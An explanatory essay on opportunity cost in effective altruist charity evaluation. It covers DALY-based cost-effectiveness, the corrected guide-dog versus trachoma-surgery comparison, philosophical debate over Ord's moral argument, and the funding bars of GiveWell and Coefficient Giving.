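# Opportunity cost in effective altruist cause prioritization

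## What a donation gives up

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using money, time or another scarce resource in a particular way. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good, apply the idea to charity. They judge a donation by comparing the good it does with the good the same money would have done in its best other use. They compare individual charities this way, and also causes, meaning broad problems such as malaria, factory farming or pandemics. They call choosing among causes in this way cause prioritization.

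Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give to one of three charities. Charity A would use it to avert 10 DALYs (disability-adjusted life years, a measure of lost health), charity B would avert 100, and charity C would avert 60. Giving to A does good, but the opportunity cost is 100 DALYs, because B was the best alternative, and the world ends up 90 DALYs worse off than it could have been. The DALYs from B and C are not added together, because $1,000 could only have paid for one of them. If the donor picks B, the opportunity cost is C's 60 DALYs, making B the only charity of the three that averts more than its opportunity cost.

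Whether the donor to A has also done something wrong is a separate, moral question, and the philosopher Toby Ord took a strong position on it in 2013.

### Measuring the good done

Cost-effectiveness is the good done per unit of money. To compare a charity that prevents deaths with one that prevents deafness, a donor needs a common unit, and the standard one in global health is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). A person's DALYs are the years of life lost by dying early plus the years lived with an illness or disability, with the second number multiplied by a weight for severity. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, gives the example of a person who is deaf for the last ten years of life and dies five years early. Deafness has a weight of 0.333, so the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. If charity A averts 10 DALYs per $1,000 and charity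 B averts 100, B is ten times as cost-effective.

The weights are judgments, and they can change. Ord thought that reasonable choices about weights and similar parameters could change the DALYs for a condition by as much as a factor of two. The weight for blindness has changed by more than that. GiveWell (2016), a nonprofit that researches and recommends charities, noted in a report on cataract surgery that the Global Burden of Disease study put blindness at 0.60 in its 2004 edition and at 0.195 in its 2010 edition. Twelve years of blindness comes to 7.2 DALYs with the first weight and 2.3 with the second, although blindness had presumably not become less severe. Ord argues that a rough measure is good enough when the options differ by a factor of a hundred. That seems right, but a threefold error can easily reverse the ranking of options that differ by a factor of two.

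A charity's average record can mislead too, because donors need to know the marginal value, the good that the next dollar will do. GiveWell illustrates this with malaria nets. A charity could spend $1 million on nets in the areas with the most malaria and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Suppose a second $1 million then has to go to areas with less malaria, where it saves 100. The charity's average cost is now about $6,700 per life, but donors who funded the second round paid $10,000 per life. In *Giving to others*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) conclude that someone with a small sum who wants to do the most good should give all of it to the single best charity, while someone with a very large sum may fill that charity's budget and should then move on to the next best.

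Then there is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the donation. GiveWell (2024) imagines making a $10 million grant to a vaccine program that looks highly cost-effective, when the government would have paid for the program anyway. The vaccinations happen either way. The grant only frees $10 million of government money for something lower on the government's list, and that lower-priority project is the grant's real effect. In terms of the earlier example, let B be the vaccine program and let the government's next project avert 20 DALYs per $1,000. A donor to B then achieves 20 DALYs and would have done better with C's 60. (If the odds that the government would step in are only even, B and C come out level.)

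Other funders' money can also make a charity look more cost-effective than it is. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses the example of a charity that spends $5,000 distributing a magic pill and gets the government to add another $5,000, together saving 1,000 lives. Dividing the charity's own spending by 1,000 gives $5 per life. But the government's $5,000 would otherwise have saved 250 lives elsewhere, so GiveWell subtracts those and credits the charity with 750 lives, at about $6.67 each.

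### The guide dog and the eye operation

The best-known illustration of this compares a guide dog with surgery for trachoma, an infectious eye disease. Jeff Kaufman, in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023), traces the comparison to a page that Giving What We Can, an organization Ord founded, put up in 2011 or earlier. In Ord's version, someone has $40,000 to spend on fighting blindness, which is about the cost of training one guide dog and its recipient in the United States. Ord wrote that trachoma surgery in Africa costs less than $20 per patient cured, so the same money could cure more than 2,000 people, and spending it on the dog wastes about 99.95% of the value.

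The $20 comes from a reference book on global health, which gave a cost of $7.14 per surgery and a cure rate of 77%. Operating on two eyes at $7.14 each and dividing by 0.77 gives about $18.50. Ord called the example unrealistic because health budgets rarely allow a choice between patients in America and patients in Africa. This matters for opportunity cost because an official doesn't give up an option that the budget never allowed. Private donors usually don't have this restriction.

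The bigger problem is that the 77% was a cure rate for trichiasis, not blindness. In trichiasis, which occurs in advanced trachoma, the eyelids turn inward and the lashes scrape the cornea. Surgery corrects the eyelid. It can stop further damage and may sharpen vision a little, but it mostly prevents blindness rather than curing it. Some of those patients would never have gone blind, and in some the lashes turn inward again after the operation.

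GiveWell staff had spotted this in 2009, four years before Ord's essay. In *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented*, they used a cost of $20 to $60 per surgery, a 50% risk of recurrence, and a 10 to 30% chance that trichiasis leads to full blindness. They estimated that averting one case of blindness takes 6 to 20 successful surgeries, a figure that already includes the recurrence risk. So averting a case costs between $120 (6 × $20) and $1,200 (20 × $60), and $40,000 averts 33 to 333 cases. They warned that the estimate of 6 to 20 surgeries could be much too high or much too low.

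The philosopher Peter Singer still used the example in 2013, when he told a TED audience that $20 to $50 would cure a blind person with trachoma. He corrected this only after a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017). He replied there that "preventing" was the right word, and that the point would be just as strong if the price of a guide dog prevented 400 cases, or even 40. An infectious disease doctor (who disclosed that she is married to Ord) defended a figure of about $100 per case. In her reading of the literature, surgeons need to treat closer to two patients than ten to prevent one case of blindness, though she acknowledged that there was no good epidemiological data.

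Pressed further, Singer conceded that he had not checked Ord's claims thoroughly enough, and switched his example to cataract surgery, which replaces a clouded lens and can restore sight. GiveWell's *Update on our views on cataract surgery*, which had just come out, gave a very rough estimate of $1,000 per severe visual impairment reversed, or 40 people for the price of one dog. The $1,000 is a round number near the top of a wide range. In its fuller report, GiveWell had assumed that an operation costs $50 to $100, that 10 to 47% of patients are blind or severely impaired beforehand, and that surgery works for 80 to 95% of those.

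| Estimate | Cost per person | People per $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: trachoma "cured" | under $20 | more than 2,000 |
| Doctor's figure in *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*: trachoma blindness prevented | about $100 | 400 |
| GiveWell: trachoma blindness prevented | $120 to $1,200 | 33 to 333 |
| GiveWell: cataract impairment reversed, full range | $112 to $1,250 | 32 to 357 |
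| GiveWell: cataract impairment reversed, round figure | about $1,000 | 40 |

Surgery helps more people than a guide dog for the same money in every row, but the original ratio is about 60 times the lowest ones. Counting the people helped is also a crude measure, because a dog helps someone live with blindness and works for about seven years, while GiveWell expected a successful cataract operation to last for the patient's remaining twelve or so years.

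The price of a guide dog is also uncertain. Plant and colleagues found that the British charity Guide Dogs spent around £74 million on its dogs in 2023 and formed 469 new partnerships, or about £158,000 each. At that price, every ratio in the table would be roughly five times as large. But this is an average, and one more dog might cost much less.

Another problem, perhaps the most serious for a donor, is that the surgeries a donation funds might have happened anyway. GiveWell (2017) talked to 17 organizations while looking for a cataract charity to recommend, then put the project on hold. Its staff could not find a good way to measure how many additional surgeries each organization caused. A shortage of surgeons, rather than money, may limit the number of operations. So the 40 to 1 ratio compares a dog with an operation, but nobody has shown that a $1,000 donation leads to an additional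 operation. Kaufman says effective altruists have mostly dropped the example because they have no well-evaluated charity to name when a listener asks where to donate. They now tend to prefer comparisons with programs that have stronger evidence, such as malaria nets at around $5,000 per life saved.

### What donors believe

Most people do not expect gaps of even 40 to 1. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare the most cost-effective charity helping the world's poorest with an average one, and to estimate how many times more lives it saved per dollar. They put the question to 168 Americans in three ways. The median answer was 2 times when they asked for the ratio directly, 1.5 when they asked how much money the average charity would need to match $1,000 given to the best one, and 1.6 when they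 calculated the ratio from guesses at the cost of saving a life. The median was also 2 among 200 Oxford students, but it was 50 among 861 effective altruists and 100 among 45 experts in fields such as health economics and charity evaluation.

Later polls found much the same among the public. Giving What We Can's *The general population cares more about effective giving than you might think* (2024) reports a survey of over 1,000 Australians, who thought the best programs were only 1.44 times better than average. The Happier Lives Institute (2025), a research group that ranks charities by the happiness they produce, asked 1,999 Americans about charities of every kind, using happiness instead of lives saved, and the median estimate was 3 times. Including all charities, rather than just poverty charities, should make the true gap considerably larger, but people's estimates barely changed.

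The true size of the gap is much less clear. Caviola and colleagues treated the experts' median as the best available estimate, but the experts' answers ranged from about 2 to 450,000, and Plant and colleagues knew of no empirical test of the hundredfold claim. The finding that lay people guess too low doesn't depend on the exact number, though, because three quarters of the experts said 14 or more, while three quarters of the lay respondents said 4 or less.

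Caviola and colleagues also tested whether the belief affects giving. They asked 423 Americans whether they would give all of a hypothetical $100 to the most cost-effective charity, or give it $60 and an average charity $40. Among participants who read that the best charities are 100 times more effective than average, 55.6% gave the whole sum to the better charity. The share was 38.0% among those who read that the ratio was 1.5, and 37.3% among those who got no figure, as one would expect if people already assume a ratio of about 1.5. Because the money was hypothetical, the effect on actual donations could be smaller.

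Even if the better charity saves only 1.5 times as many lives per dollar as the other, a donor who only wants to save the most lives should give it everything, as long as it can use another $100 as well as the last. Splitting the money at that ratio gives up about 13% of the good it could have done. At a ratio of 100, splitting gives up nearly 40%, and 44% of the people who had just read that figure still chose to split.

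## Ord's argument that cost-effectiveness is a moral requirement

Ord wrote his 2013 essay for the Center for Global Development, a policy research organization, and aimed it at the people who decide how to spend health budgets. He thought most of them paid far too little attention to cost-effectiveness, and that thousands or even millions of people died as a result. His argument goes roughly like this:

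1. A funder has a fixed budget, so money spent on one health intervention can't also pay for another.
2. Interventions differ enormously in how much health they buy per dollar.
3. Every plausible ethical theory gives weight to consequences, especially when many lives depend on a decision.
4. No other moral consideration in these choices comes close to outweighing the difference in consequences.
5. So funders must actively look for the most cost-effective interventions and move most of their money to them.

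Ord's conclusion requires more than running existing programs efficiently, because he thinks improving a single intervention gains little compared with switching to a better one.

### The fixed budget

Ord uses the fixed budget to answer people who dislike putting a price on a life. Suppose a health ministry can save 1,000 lives with one program or 10,000 with another, for the same money. The ministry can compare the number of lives saved without deciding how many dollars a life is worth. Ord contrasts this with cost-benefit analysis, in which economists value a benefit by what the recipients would pay for it. Rich people can pay more, so that method gives more weight to benefits they receive.

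Switching programs in this example saves 9,000 extra lives. Doubling the better program's budget would save another 10,000, so switching does 90% as much good. In general, if the better program is *r* times as cost-effective, switching does 1 − 1/*r* as much good as doubling its budget. At *r* = 1.3 that is only 23%, which may be why people who are used to small differences in cost-effectiveness think first of raising more funds.

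The assumption suits a ministry, which has to spend its budget on health, better than a private donor, who can also keep the money.

### How much interventions differ

The estimates come from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), the 2006 reference book that is also the source of the $20 figure for trachoma surgery. Of the 108 interventions Ord looks at, the worst averts 0.02 DALYs per $1,000, the median averts 5, and the best averts 300. Moving money from the worst to the best would do 15,000 times as much good, and moving it from the median to the best would do 60 times as much. If a funder spent the same amount on every intervention, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

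Interventions against a single disease can be almost as far apart. The worst of the 108 is surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs are about 50 times as cost-effective as the surgery, and preventing transmission from mother to child is five times as cost-effective as the drugs. Distributing condoms is about twice as good again, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers is about twice as good as condoms. From surgery to education, the difference is 1,400-fold. (Ord says that choosing the median intervention can lose 85% of the possible value. He seems to have these five HIV interventions in mind, because on the full list it would lose 98%.)

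Ord knew that these were rough estimates. He replied that even if the best interventions are only a tenth as good as DCP2 suggests and the worst are ten times better, the best are still 150 times as good as the worst.

A tenfold allowance was too small for at least one estimate. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011), published two years before Ord's essay, described a hundredfold error. DCP2 put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, which ranked the treatment second in the book for cost-effectiveness. GiveWell wrote to six scholars over several months before getting the spreadsheet behind that figure. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the symptom as having it, which overstated the number of cases 20-fold. It also applied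 figures for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which added a factor of five. The disability weight was wrong too, because the published tables had swapped the weights for two symptoms and listed 0.463 instead of 0.024.

After correcting these and two other errors, GiveWell got $326.43 per DALY. In Ord's units, deworming drops from 293 DALYs per $1,000, close to his maximum, to about 3, below his median. GiveWell considered the corrected figure too pessimistic, partly because it left out long-term effects, and put the real cost at $30 to $80 per DALY, or 13 to 33 DALYs per $1,000. The deworming figures were the only ones in DCP2 that GiveWell had enough information to examine closely, so it couldn't tell how many others had similar problems.

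Even random errors make the interventions at the top of a ranking look better than they are. Suppose ten interventions all avert 20 DALYs per $1,000, but five of the estimates are twice as high as they should be and five are half as high. The first five will look four times as good as the others, and a donor who picks one of them expecting to avert 40 DALYs per $1,000 will avert 20. Real interventions do differ, but those at the top of a list are more likely to have had errors in their favor, so a second, more careful estimate will usually be lower, an effect known as regression to the mean.

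Benjamin Todd calculates how large this effect might be in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a review for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the top interventions would be about half as good as they look. With a correlation of 0.5, they would shrink by a factor of 50. Estimates for malaria nets fell by a factor of 15, from 90 DALYs averted per $1,000 in DCP2 to about 6 implied by GiveWell's 2022 estimates (at under $5,000 per life and 30 DALYs per life). Todd thinks charities using up the best opportunities caused some of the drop, but that the inaccuracy of the earlier estimate caused most of it.

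The third edition of the book, DCP3, has the same problem. A power law with an exponent of about 1.11 fits its estimates for 93 interventions well, although a log-normal curve does too. With that exponent, about 8% of the interventions that exceed any given level of cost-effectiveness also exceed ten times that level. But estimation errors make outstanding interventions look more common than they are. Simulations suggest that with typical errors of 50%, the true exponent would be about 1.15, which would barely change the 8% figure. With typical errors of 100%, the exponent would be about 1.8 and the figure would fall below 2%.

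Other datasets have similar spreads, so Ord's pattern isn't a quirk of one book. 80,000 Hours compares the average of the top 2.5% of interventions with the median and the mean in each:

| Dataset | Top 2.5% compared with median | Top 2.5% compared with mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (DCP2) | 52 times | 11 times |
| Health in developing countries (DCP3) | 38 times | 10 times |
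| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social programs (those with positive effects) | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Climate policies | 18 times | 8 times |
| School education in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

UK education is the clear exception, perhaps because most of its figures average many studies and so contain less noise. The row for US social programs leaves out the roughly 19% that made people worse off.

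The two columns differ widely, and the right one to use depends on what the donor would have done otherwise. If nine interventions avert 5 DALYs per $1,000 and one averts 185, the median is 5 and the best intervention is 37 times the median. But a donor who picks at random has a one in ten chance of choosing the best, and can expect to avert the mean, (9 × 5 + 185) / 10 = 23 DALYs per $1,000. Careful research improves on a random choice by a factor of about 8. The median is the better comparison for a donor who has already settled on a typical intervention.

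After allowing for noise, Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and he thinks the lower end is more likely. Including work that is hard to measure, such as lobbying or basic research, might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10, but he has no data on that.

Brian Tomasik, a writer on effective altruism, suspects that the expected differences between charities within a field are usually less than fivefold. One of his reasons is that charities have many side effects, such as training staff or advancing research, and a charity that is far ahead on its main goal is unlikely to be equally far ahead on everything else. In his example, one charity scores 1,000 on its main goal and another scores 1. After he adds three side effects to each, the totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147. He also points out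 that an impressive charity is more likely to find other donors, so each additional donation to it matters less.

If the best options are 10 times as cost-effective as the mean, a funder who chooses at random gives up, on average, 90% of the good the money could have done. If they are 3 times as cost-effective, the loss is 67%. That is still large, but Ord wrote of losing 99% or more, and he relied on the size of the loss to argue that other moral considerations couldn't outweigh it.

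### Fairness to people who are expensive to help

Few people deny that consequences matter, but some philosophers deny that a rescuer must save the larger group. John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five others may flip a coin. Ord would presumably call that implausible. But a theory can treat consequences as important and still let something else decide the case, so Ord's argument depends heavily on his further claim that there are "no serious moral factors counting in the opposite direction."

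The claim seems right for rights and virtue. A ministry that funds condoms instead of cancer surgery doesn't normally violate anyone's rights. Fairness is a harder case. Ord's example is a program that treats a million people in a fairly rich city, when it could have treated a million people spread between the city and the poorer countryside. He agrees that the first option may be worse, but not so much worse that 99% of the value is lost. In this example, though, choosing the fairer option doesn't mean treating fewer people.

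Mark Goldring of the charity Oxfam has given an example in which fairness is expensive. For the same money, a charity might get only a few children into school in South Sudan, where the barriers are high, but many more in Bangladesh. Goldring thinks the charity still shouldn't work only in Bangladesh, because that would abandon the South Sudanese children.

Spending the money in South Sudan, however, leaves a larger number of Bangladeshi children out of school, and they didn't choose where they were born either. Goldring's defenders can answer that helping the South Sudanese children matters more because they are in greater need. That view is reasonable, and a funder can include it in the comparison as a weight. If a school place in South Sudan counts for three times as much as one in Bangladesh, the charity should prefer South Sudan unless a place there costs more than three times as much.

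A modest weight can change the decision when the gap in cost-effectiveness is small. Suppose the same money would put either 1,000 boys or 800 girls in school, because girls face more barriers. Giving each girl's schooling more than 1.25 times the weight of a boy's would favor the girls. When the gap is very large, any weight big enough to change the decision is hard to defend. Hardly anyone would educate one child in South Sudan and ten in Bangladesh if the same money could educate 10,000 in Bangladesh. People who reject fixed weights still have to say roughly how large a gap would change their decision. Any answer will look somewhat arbitrary, though that is true of most moral views that include more than one value.

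Another worry is that if every charity followed Ord's advice, they would all leave South Sudan. Rising costs in Bangladesh might prevent this, because the cheapest school places there would fill up first. But if even the last places in Bangladesh were cheaper than the first ones in South Sudan, South Sudanese children would have to wait until everyone else was in school. Some people will find that unacceptable however large the price difference. For everyone else, fairness probably can't justify giving up 99% of the good, but it might well justify choosing an option that does a third as much. Ord's claim is therefore much easier to defend for hundredfold gaps than for the threefold gaps that may be common once funders account for noise in the estimates.

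### Donors who could keep the money

Ord's officials have to spend their budgets on something, but most people think a private donor may keep her money, at least when giving it away would be a real sacrifice. The philosopher Theron Pummer argues in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) that such a donor can still do wrong by giving to a mediocre charity, even though that is better than giving nothing. On his view, she has a conditional obligation to give where it does more good if she gives at all.

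In Pummer's main example, Arm Donor, one runaway train is heading for a stranger and another is heading for a hundred strangers. You can stop only one of them, by putting your arm in its way, and you will lose the arm. Pummer assumes that this sacrifice is too much to demand, so you may do nothing. You may also save the hundred. But it seems wrong to give up your arm to save the one when the same sacrifice would have saved the hundred.

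He draws from this a general principle, Avoid Gratuitous Worseness, that it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative if the better act would require no greater sacrifice and everything else is equal. If it is wrong to waste an arm this way, he sees no reason why money should be different. Owning the money may explain why you can keep it, but it's a poor excuse for saving one person when the same amount would save a hundred.

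Pummer uses "cost" to mean any loss to the donor, including to her projects and personal concerns. A donor who cares deeply about blindness may therefore stay with it rather than give to a slightly better charity in another field, because switching would be an extra loss to her. But she can't choose a blindness charity that does far less good than another blindness charity she cares about equally. The choice between a guide dog and eye surgery is an example, unless she is also especially fond of dogs.

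One objection is that people who accept this argument will stop giving, since that is the cheapest way to avoid doing wrong. Pummer doubts that many would, and adds that even if many did, a small number switching to much better charities could make up for it. If the better charity is *r* times as good, the total good done stays the same when 1 in *r* donors switches and the rest stop giving. That is 1 in 100 donors for a hundredfold gap, but 1 in 3 for a threefold gap.

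The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, thinks that ordinary charitable giving differs from such rescues. He considers Leona Helmsley, an American businesswoman who left most of a fortune of between $3 billion and $8 billion to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. She could have helped people instead. But she cared about dogs and seems to have disliked most people, so giving to people would have cost her more. If the cost of giving already excused her from giving anything, McMahan asks, how could she have a duty to accept an even greater cost? He also notes that the dogs would have been worse off if the money had gone to people, so her failure to do more good was not simply gratuitous. (He doubts that most of the money was morally hers in the first place, and his defense covers only the part that was.)

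Pummer, who had read a draft of McMahan's chapter, replied to the point about personal sacrifice by changing Arm Donor. Suppose you would lose your arm and also get a mild sore throat if you saved the hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one. A mild preference for dogs would therefore not excuse Helmsley, although a lifelong devotion to them might. The point about the dogs is weaker, because the one stranger in Arm Donor is also worse off if you save the hundred, which hardly makes it acceptable to save the one.

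McMahan's more interesting argument concerns when the choice is made. He takes a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which someone enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry out only one. She needn't have gone in, but now that she has taken the risk, saving the child requires no further sacrifice, and it would be wrong to take the bird. McMahan then puts the child and the bird near different entrances. The rescuer now has to choose between them before she takes any risk, and if she goes in for the bird, she never gets the chance to save the child without further sacrifice. McMahan thinks charitable giving is like the second case, because donors choose a charity before they give up the money.

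This gives donors a possible excuse that Ord's officials don't have, because taxpayers have already given up the money in a health budget. A foundation that can't take its money back doesn't have this excuse either.

But Arm Donor also requires you to choose before you lose your arm, so anyone who thinks it is wrong to save the one should doubt that the order matters this much. McMahan himself finds it counterintuitive that the rescuer may choose the entrance near the bird when the other one is no more dangerous, and hard to accept that someone who refuses to do the most good must therefore do none. In one of his examples, a racist is willing to make a great sacrifice to save a white person, but refuses to save a black person as well, though this would take no further sacrifice. If saving only the white person is forbidden and saving nobody is allowed, he seems morally required to let both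 die. McMahan tentatively suggests that doing less good in such cases may be wrong without being impermissible, though he isn't sure this is coherent.

In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, Thomas Sinclair (2018) objects to how philosophers argue from rescue cases to charity. In his view, Pummer and Joe Horton, who makes a similar argument, assume that people should do the most good by default and need an excuse, usually a personal sacrifice, to do anything else. Sinclair thinks someone who really rejects consequentialism should start from the duties people have and the claims others have on them. A drowning person may have a claim to rescue, but nobody has a claim to every benefit a donor could provide. An obligation to choose the better option would then apply only where people have such claims, and even there it might not always favor the larger number.

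In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) offer a principle that fits this view fairly well. They say that people have a claim to aid if they are badly enough off and a donor can help them enough, and that it is wrong to make a sacrifice to meet some claims when the same sacrifice would meet weightier ones. This principle seems to cover malaria, blindness and most of the other conditions on Ord's list, but it doesn't apply to a choice between an opera house and a museum.

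In a later article, *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair considers whether donors face claims like these at all. He agrees that distance doesn't matter in itself, and suggests that what matters is whether someone has taken in a particular person's plight. A passerby who watches a child drown in a shallow pond shows a terrible disregard for that child, but a cyclist who fails to notice a child slipping out of a school gate toward a river doesn't, even if he has warned the authorities for years that this would happen one day. Sinclair thinks most donors are more like the cyclist, because they know about poverty in general but not about any particular person their money would save.

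Sinclair doesn't claim to have fully defended this account. The account does more to excuse people who never think about giving than people who compare two charities, see that one would save many more lives, and choose the other. Such a donor might reply that the people in the comparison are only numbers to her, but that applies equally to those she helped and those she passed over.

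## Funding bars, the last dollar and risky grants

A foundation that has committed its money to charity only has to decide which grants to make and when, whereas a private donor may also be free to keep her money. In principle, the foundation ranks every possible grant by the good it would do per dollar, starts at the top, and works down until the money runs out. Its funding bar is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant it can afford. Any new proposal has to beat the bar, because the foundation would have to drop that last grant to pay for it.

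Suppose a funder has $20 million and three possible grants of $10 million each. Malaria nets would avert 30 DALYs per $1,000, vaccines 20, and a water program 10. The funder pays for the nets and the vaccines, so its bar is 20. If its budget grows to $30 million, it can pay for the water program too, and the bar falls to 10. The total rises from 500,000 DALYs averted to 600,000, although the average per dollar falls. If someone finds a $10 million grant that averts 40 DALYs per $1,000, a funder with $20 million should drop the vaccines, and its bar rises from 20 to 30.

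Two funders with different bars can do more good by moving money between them. Suppose one is about to spend its last $1 million averting 10 DALYs per $1,000, while the other could avert 20 per $1,000 with another $1 million. Transferring the money averts 20,000 DALYs instead of 10,000. Further transfers gain less and less, and they stop helping once the bars are equal.

### GiveWell's benchmark

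GiveWell expresses its bar as a multiple of a benchmark, which is the value of giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day. GiveWell (2026) defines one unit of value as doubling that person's consumption for a year and puts the value of a dollar of cash at about 0.003 units, so one unit costs about $330. This is less than $785, the total for a year at $2.15 a day, because the $2.15 is adjusted for local prices and a dollar buys more in a poor country. The benchmark leaves out any effect of the cash on health, deaths or the wider community.

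Until November 2025, GiveWell called this benchmark "cash" and based it on the main program of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to very poor people. Then new research convinced GiveWell that the program was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. GiveWell kept the benchmark at the same value and stopped tying it to GiveDirectly, so that its other estimates would stay comparable over time. A program at 6 times the benchmark is therefore 1.5 to 2 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's.

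GiveWell tries to set its bar so that it can fund every opportunity it finds above that level. Around 2021 the bar was roughly 10 times the benchmark. At the start of 2026 it was 8 times, and by May GiveWell had lowered it to 6 because it expected more money. At 8 times the benchmark a unit of value costs about $42, and at 6 times about $56. GiveWell (2026) estimates that lowering the bar may lead to around $90 million in grants that year that it might not otherwise have made, although most of the programs it funds are well above the bar. GiveWell considers its numbers extremely rough, and when two estimates are close it relies on other factors, such as an organization's track record.

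### Coefficient Giving's bar

Coefficient Giving, which began as part of GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines its unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. A dollar for someone who earns $500 a year is therefore worth 50,000 / 500 = 100 units, or "100x."

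Coefficient counts a healthy year of life as 100,000 units, so a program that provides a healthy year for $100 scores 1,000x. The 100,000 figure is a judgment call. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for a healthy year, which would put the value between 25,000 and 500,000 units.

Open Philanthropy's first bar, in 2015, was 100x. Its post *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains the arithmetic. Income per person was about $34,000 in the United States and about $290 among the people GiveDirectly helped. After 10% overhead, the $34,000 that would double one American's income for a year could double the incomes of about 106 recipients. Open Philanthropy thought it could give away almost any amount this way, so it saw no reason to accept less than 100x.

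By 2019 GiveWell had found large opportunities at 5 to 15 times the value of cash. That implied a bar of 500x to 1,500x, which Open Philanthropy rounded to 1,000x. Its staff had made rough estimates for 33 of its own large grants in areas such as US policy and scientific research. All 33 reached 100x, but only eight met the new 1,000x bar. The estimates were probably too high, because program officers made them for grants they already wanted to recommend.

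The later changes look like this:

| Date | Bar | Most it would pay per healthy year | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $83 to $91 | $350 million in 2022 |
| October 2023 | just over 2,000x | just under $50 | $300 million over three years |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | about $50 | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | about $100 | $1 billion for 2026 |

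(The 1,000x of 2019 was stricter on health than the 1,000x of 2026, because Open Philanthropy then valued a healthy year at only 50,000 units.)

Open Philanthropy raised its bar in 2023 partly because its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021 and partly because it had found better grants in new areas such as air quality in South Asia. Berger and Oehlsen, who announced that year's allocation for Open Philanthropy, explained why its funding for GiveWell changes so much when the bar moves. Other donors already pay for most of GiveWell's best opportunities, so Open Philanthropy's money goes to those near the bar. There are many of these because buying more nets or medicines is fairly easy.

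Berger and Oehlsen thought GiveWell came much closer than their own organization, Open Philanthropy, to ranking all its grants and funding them from the top down. Open Philanthropy gave each program a budget and often deferred to the program's staff. It had already promised about 75% of what it planned to spend on its own global health and wellbeing grants in 2024, and Berger and Oehlsen expected some of those grants to fall below the bar.

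### Are the two bars equal?

To compare its bar with GiveWell's, Coefficient has to convert one set of units into the other. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts 9 times GiveWell's benchmark at roughly 2,000x, so 1,000x is about 4.5 times the benchmark. A rough reconstruction of the conversion goes like this:

1. With logarithmic utility, doubling someone's income for a year is worth 50,000 × ln 2, or about 34,700 units. A dollar at GiveWell's benchmark buys about 0.003 doublings, so the benchmark is worth about 104x.
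2. Coefficient gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, and about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants are health benefits. Multiplying by 1 + (0.25 × 0.77) = 1.19 gives about 124x.
3. Coefficient's staff tend to arrive at higher estimates than GiveWell's staff do for the same grant. Coefficient corrects for this by multiplying by 1.6, which it calls a "fudge factor." That gives about 198x.

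Nine times 198x is about 1,800x, which is close enough to 2,000x given that the 0.003 is a rounded figure.

By Coefficient's conversion, its bar in July 2026 was 4.5 times the benchmark and GiveWell's was 6 times, so a dollar moved from Coefficient's weakest grants to GiveWell's weakest would do a third more good. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives this as the most important reason for sending so much of its new spending to GiveWell. The extra money should bring the bars closer together. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, Coefficient will consider raising its own or sending GiveWell more.

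### Giving now or later

A foundation can also move money between years. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the reasoning in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Money that a foundation saves today ends up funding the least valuable grant it will ever make, known as its last dollar. So each year it should fund every opportunity better than that grant and save the remaining money. Investment returns are a reason to wait, but good opportunities may disappear as other donors fund them or the world gets richer. If savings grow by 5% a year, waiting a year is better only if next year's opportunities are less than about 5% worse.

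In 2016 Open Philanthropy leaned toward waiting to give. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) imagined four ways it might later discover a much better use for billions of dollars. It might decide, for example, that animals or future generations mattered more than it had assumed. If each had an independent 10% chance of leading to something five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the saved money did no good in the other 66% of cases, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times that of giving to the top charities immediately.

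Karnofsky had very little confidence in this, and the 10% figures were only an illustration. The reasoning was also harder to use than the old 100x bar. He found that it hardly helped him choose between particular grants, because so much depended on questions he couldn't answer.

By July 2026 Coefficient wanted to spend faster. It expected Good Ventures and other donors to give much more money for global health in the coming years, which would lower the funding bar, and it preferred to save lives while doing so was still cheap. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so funding them early would help them absorb larger sums later.

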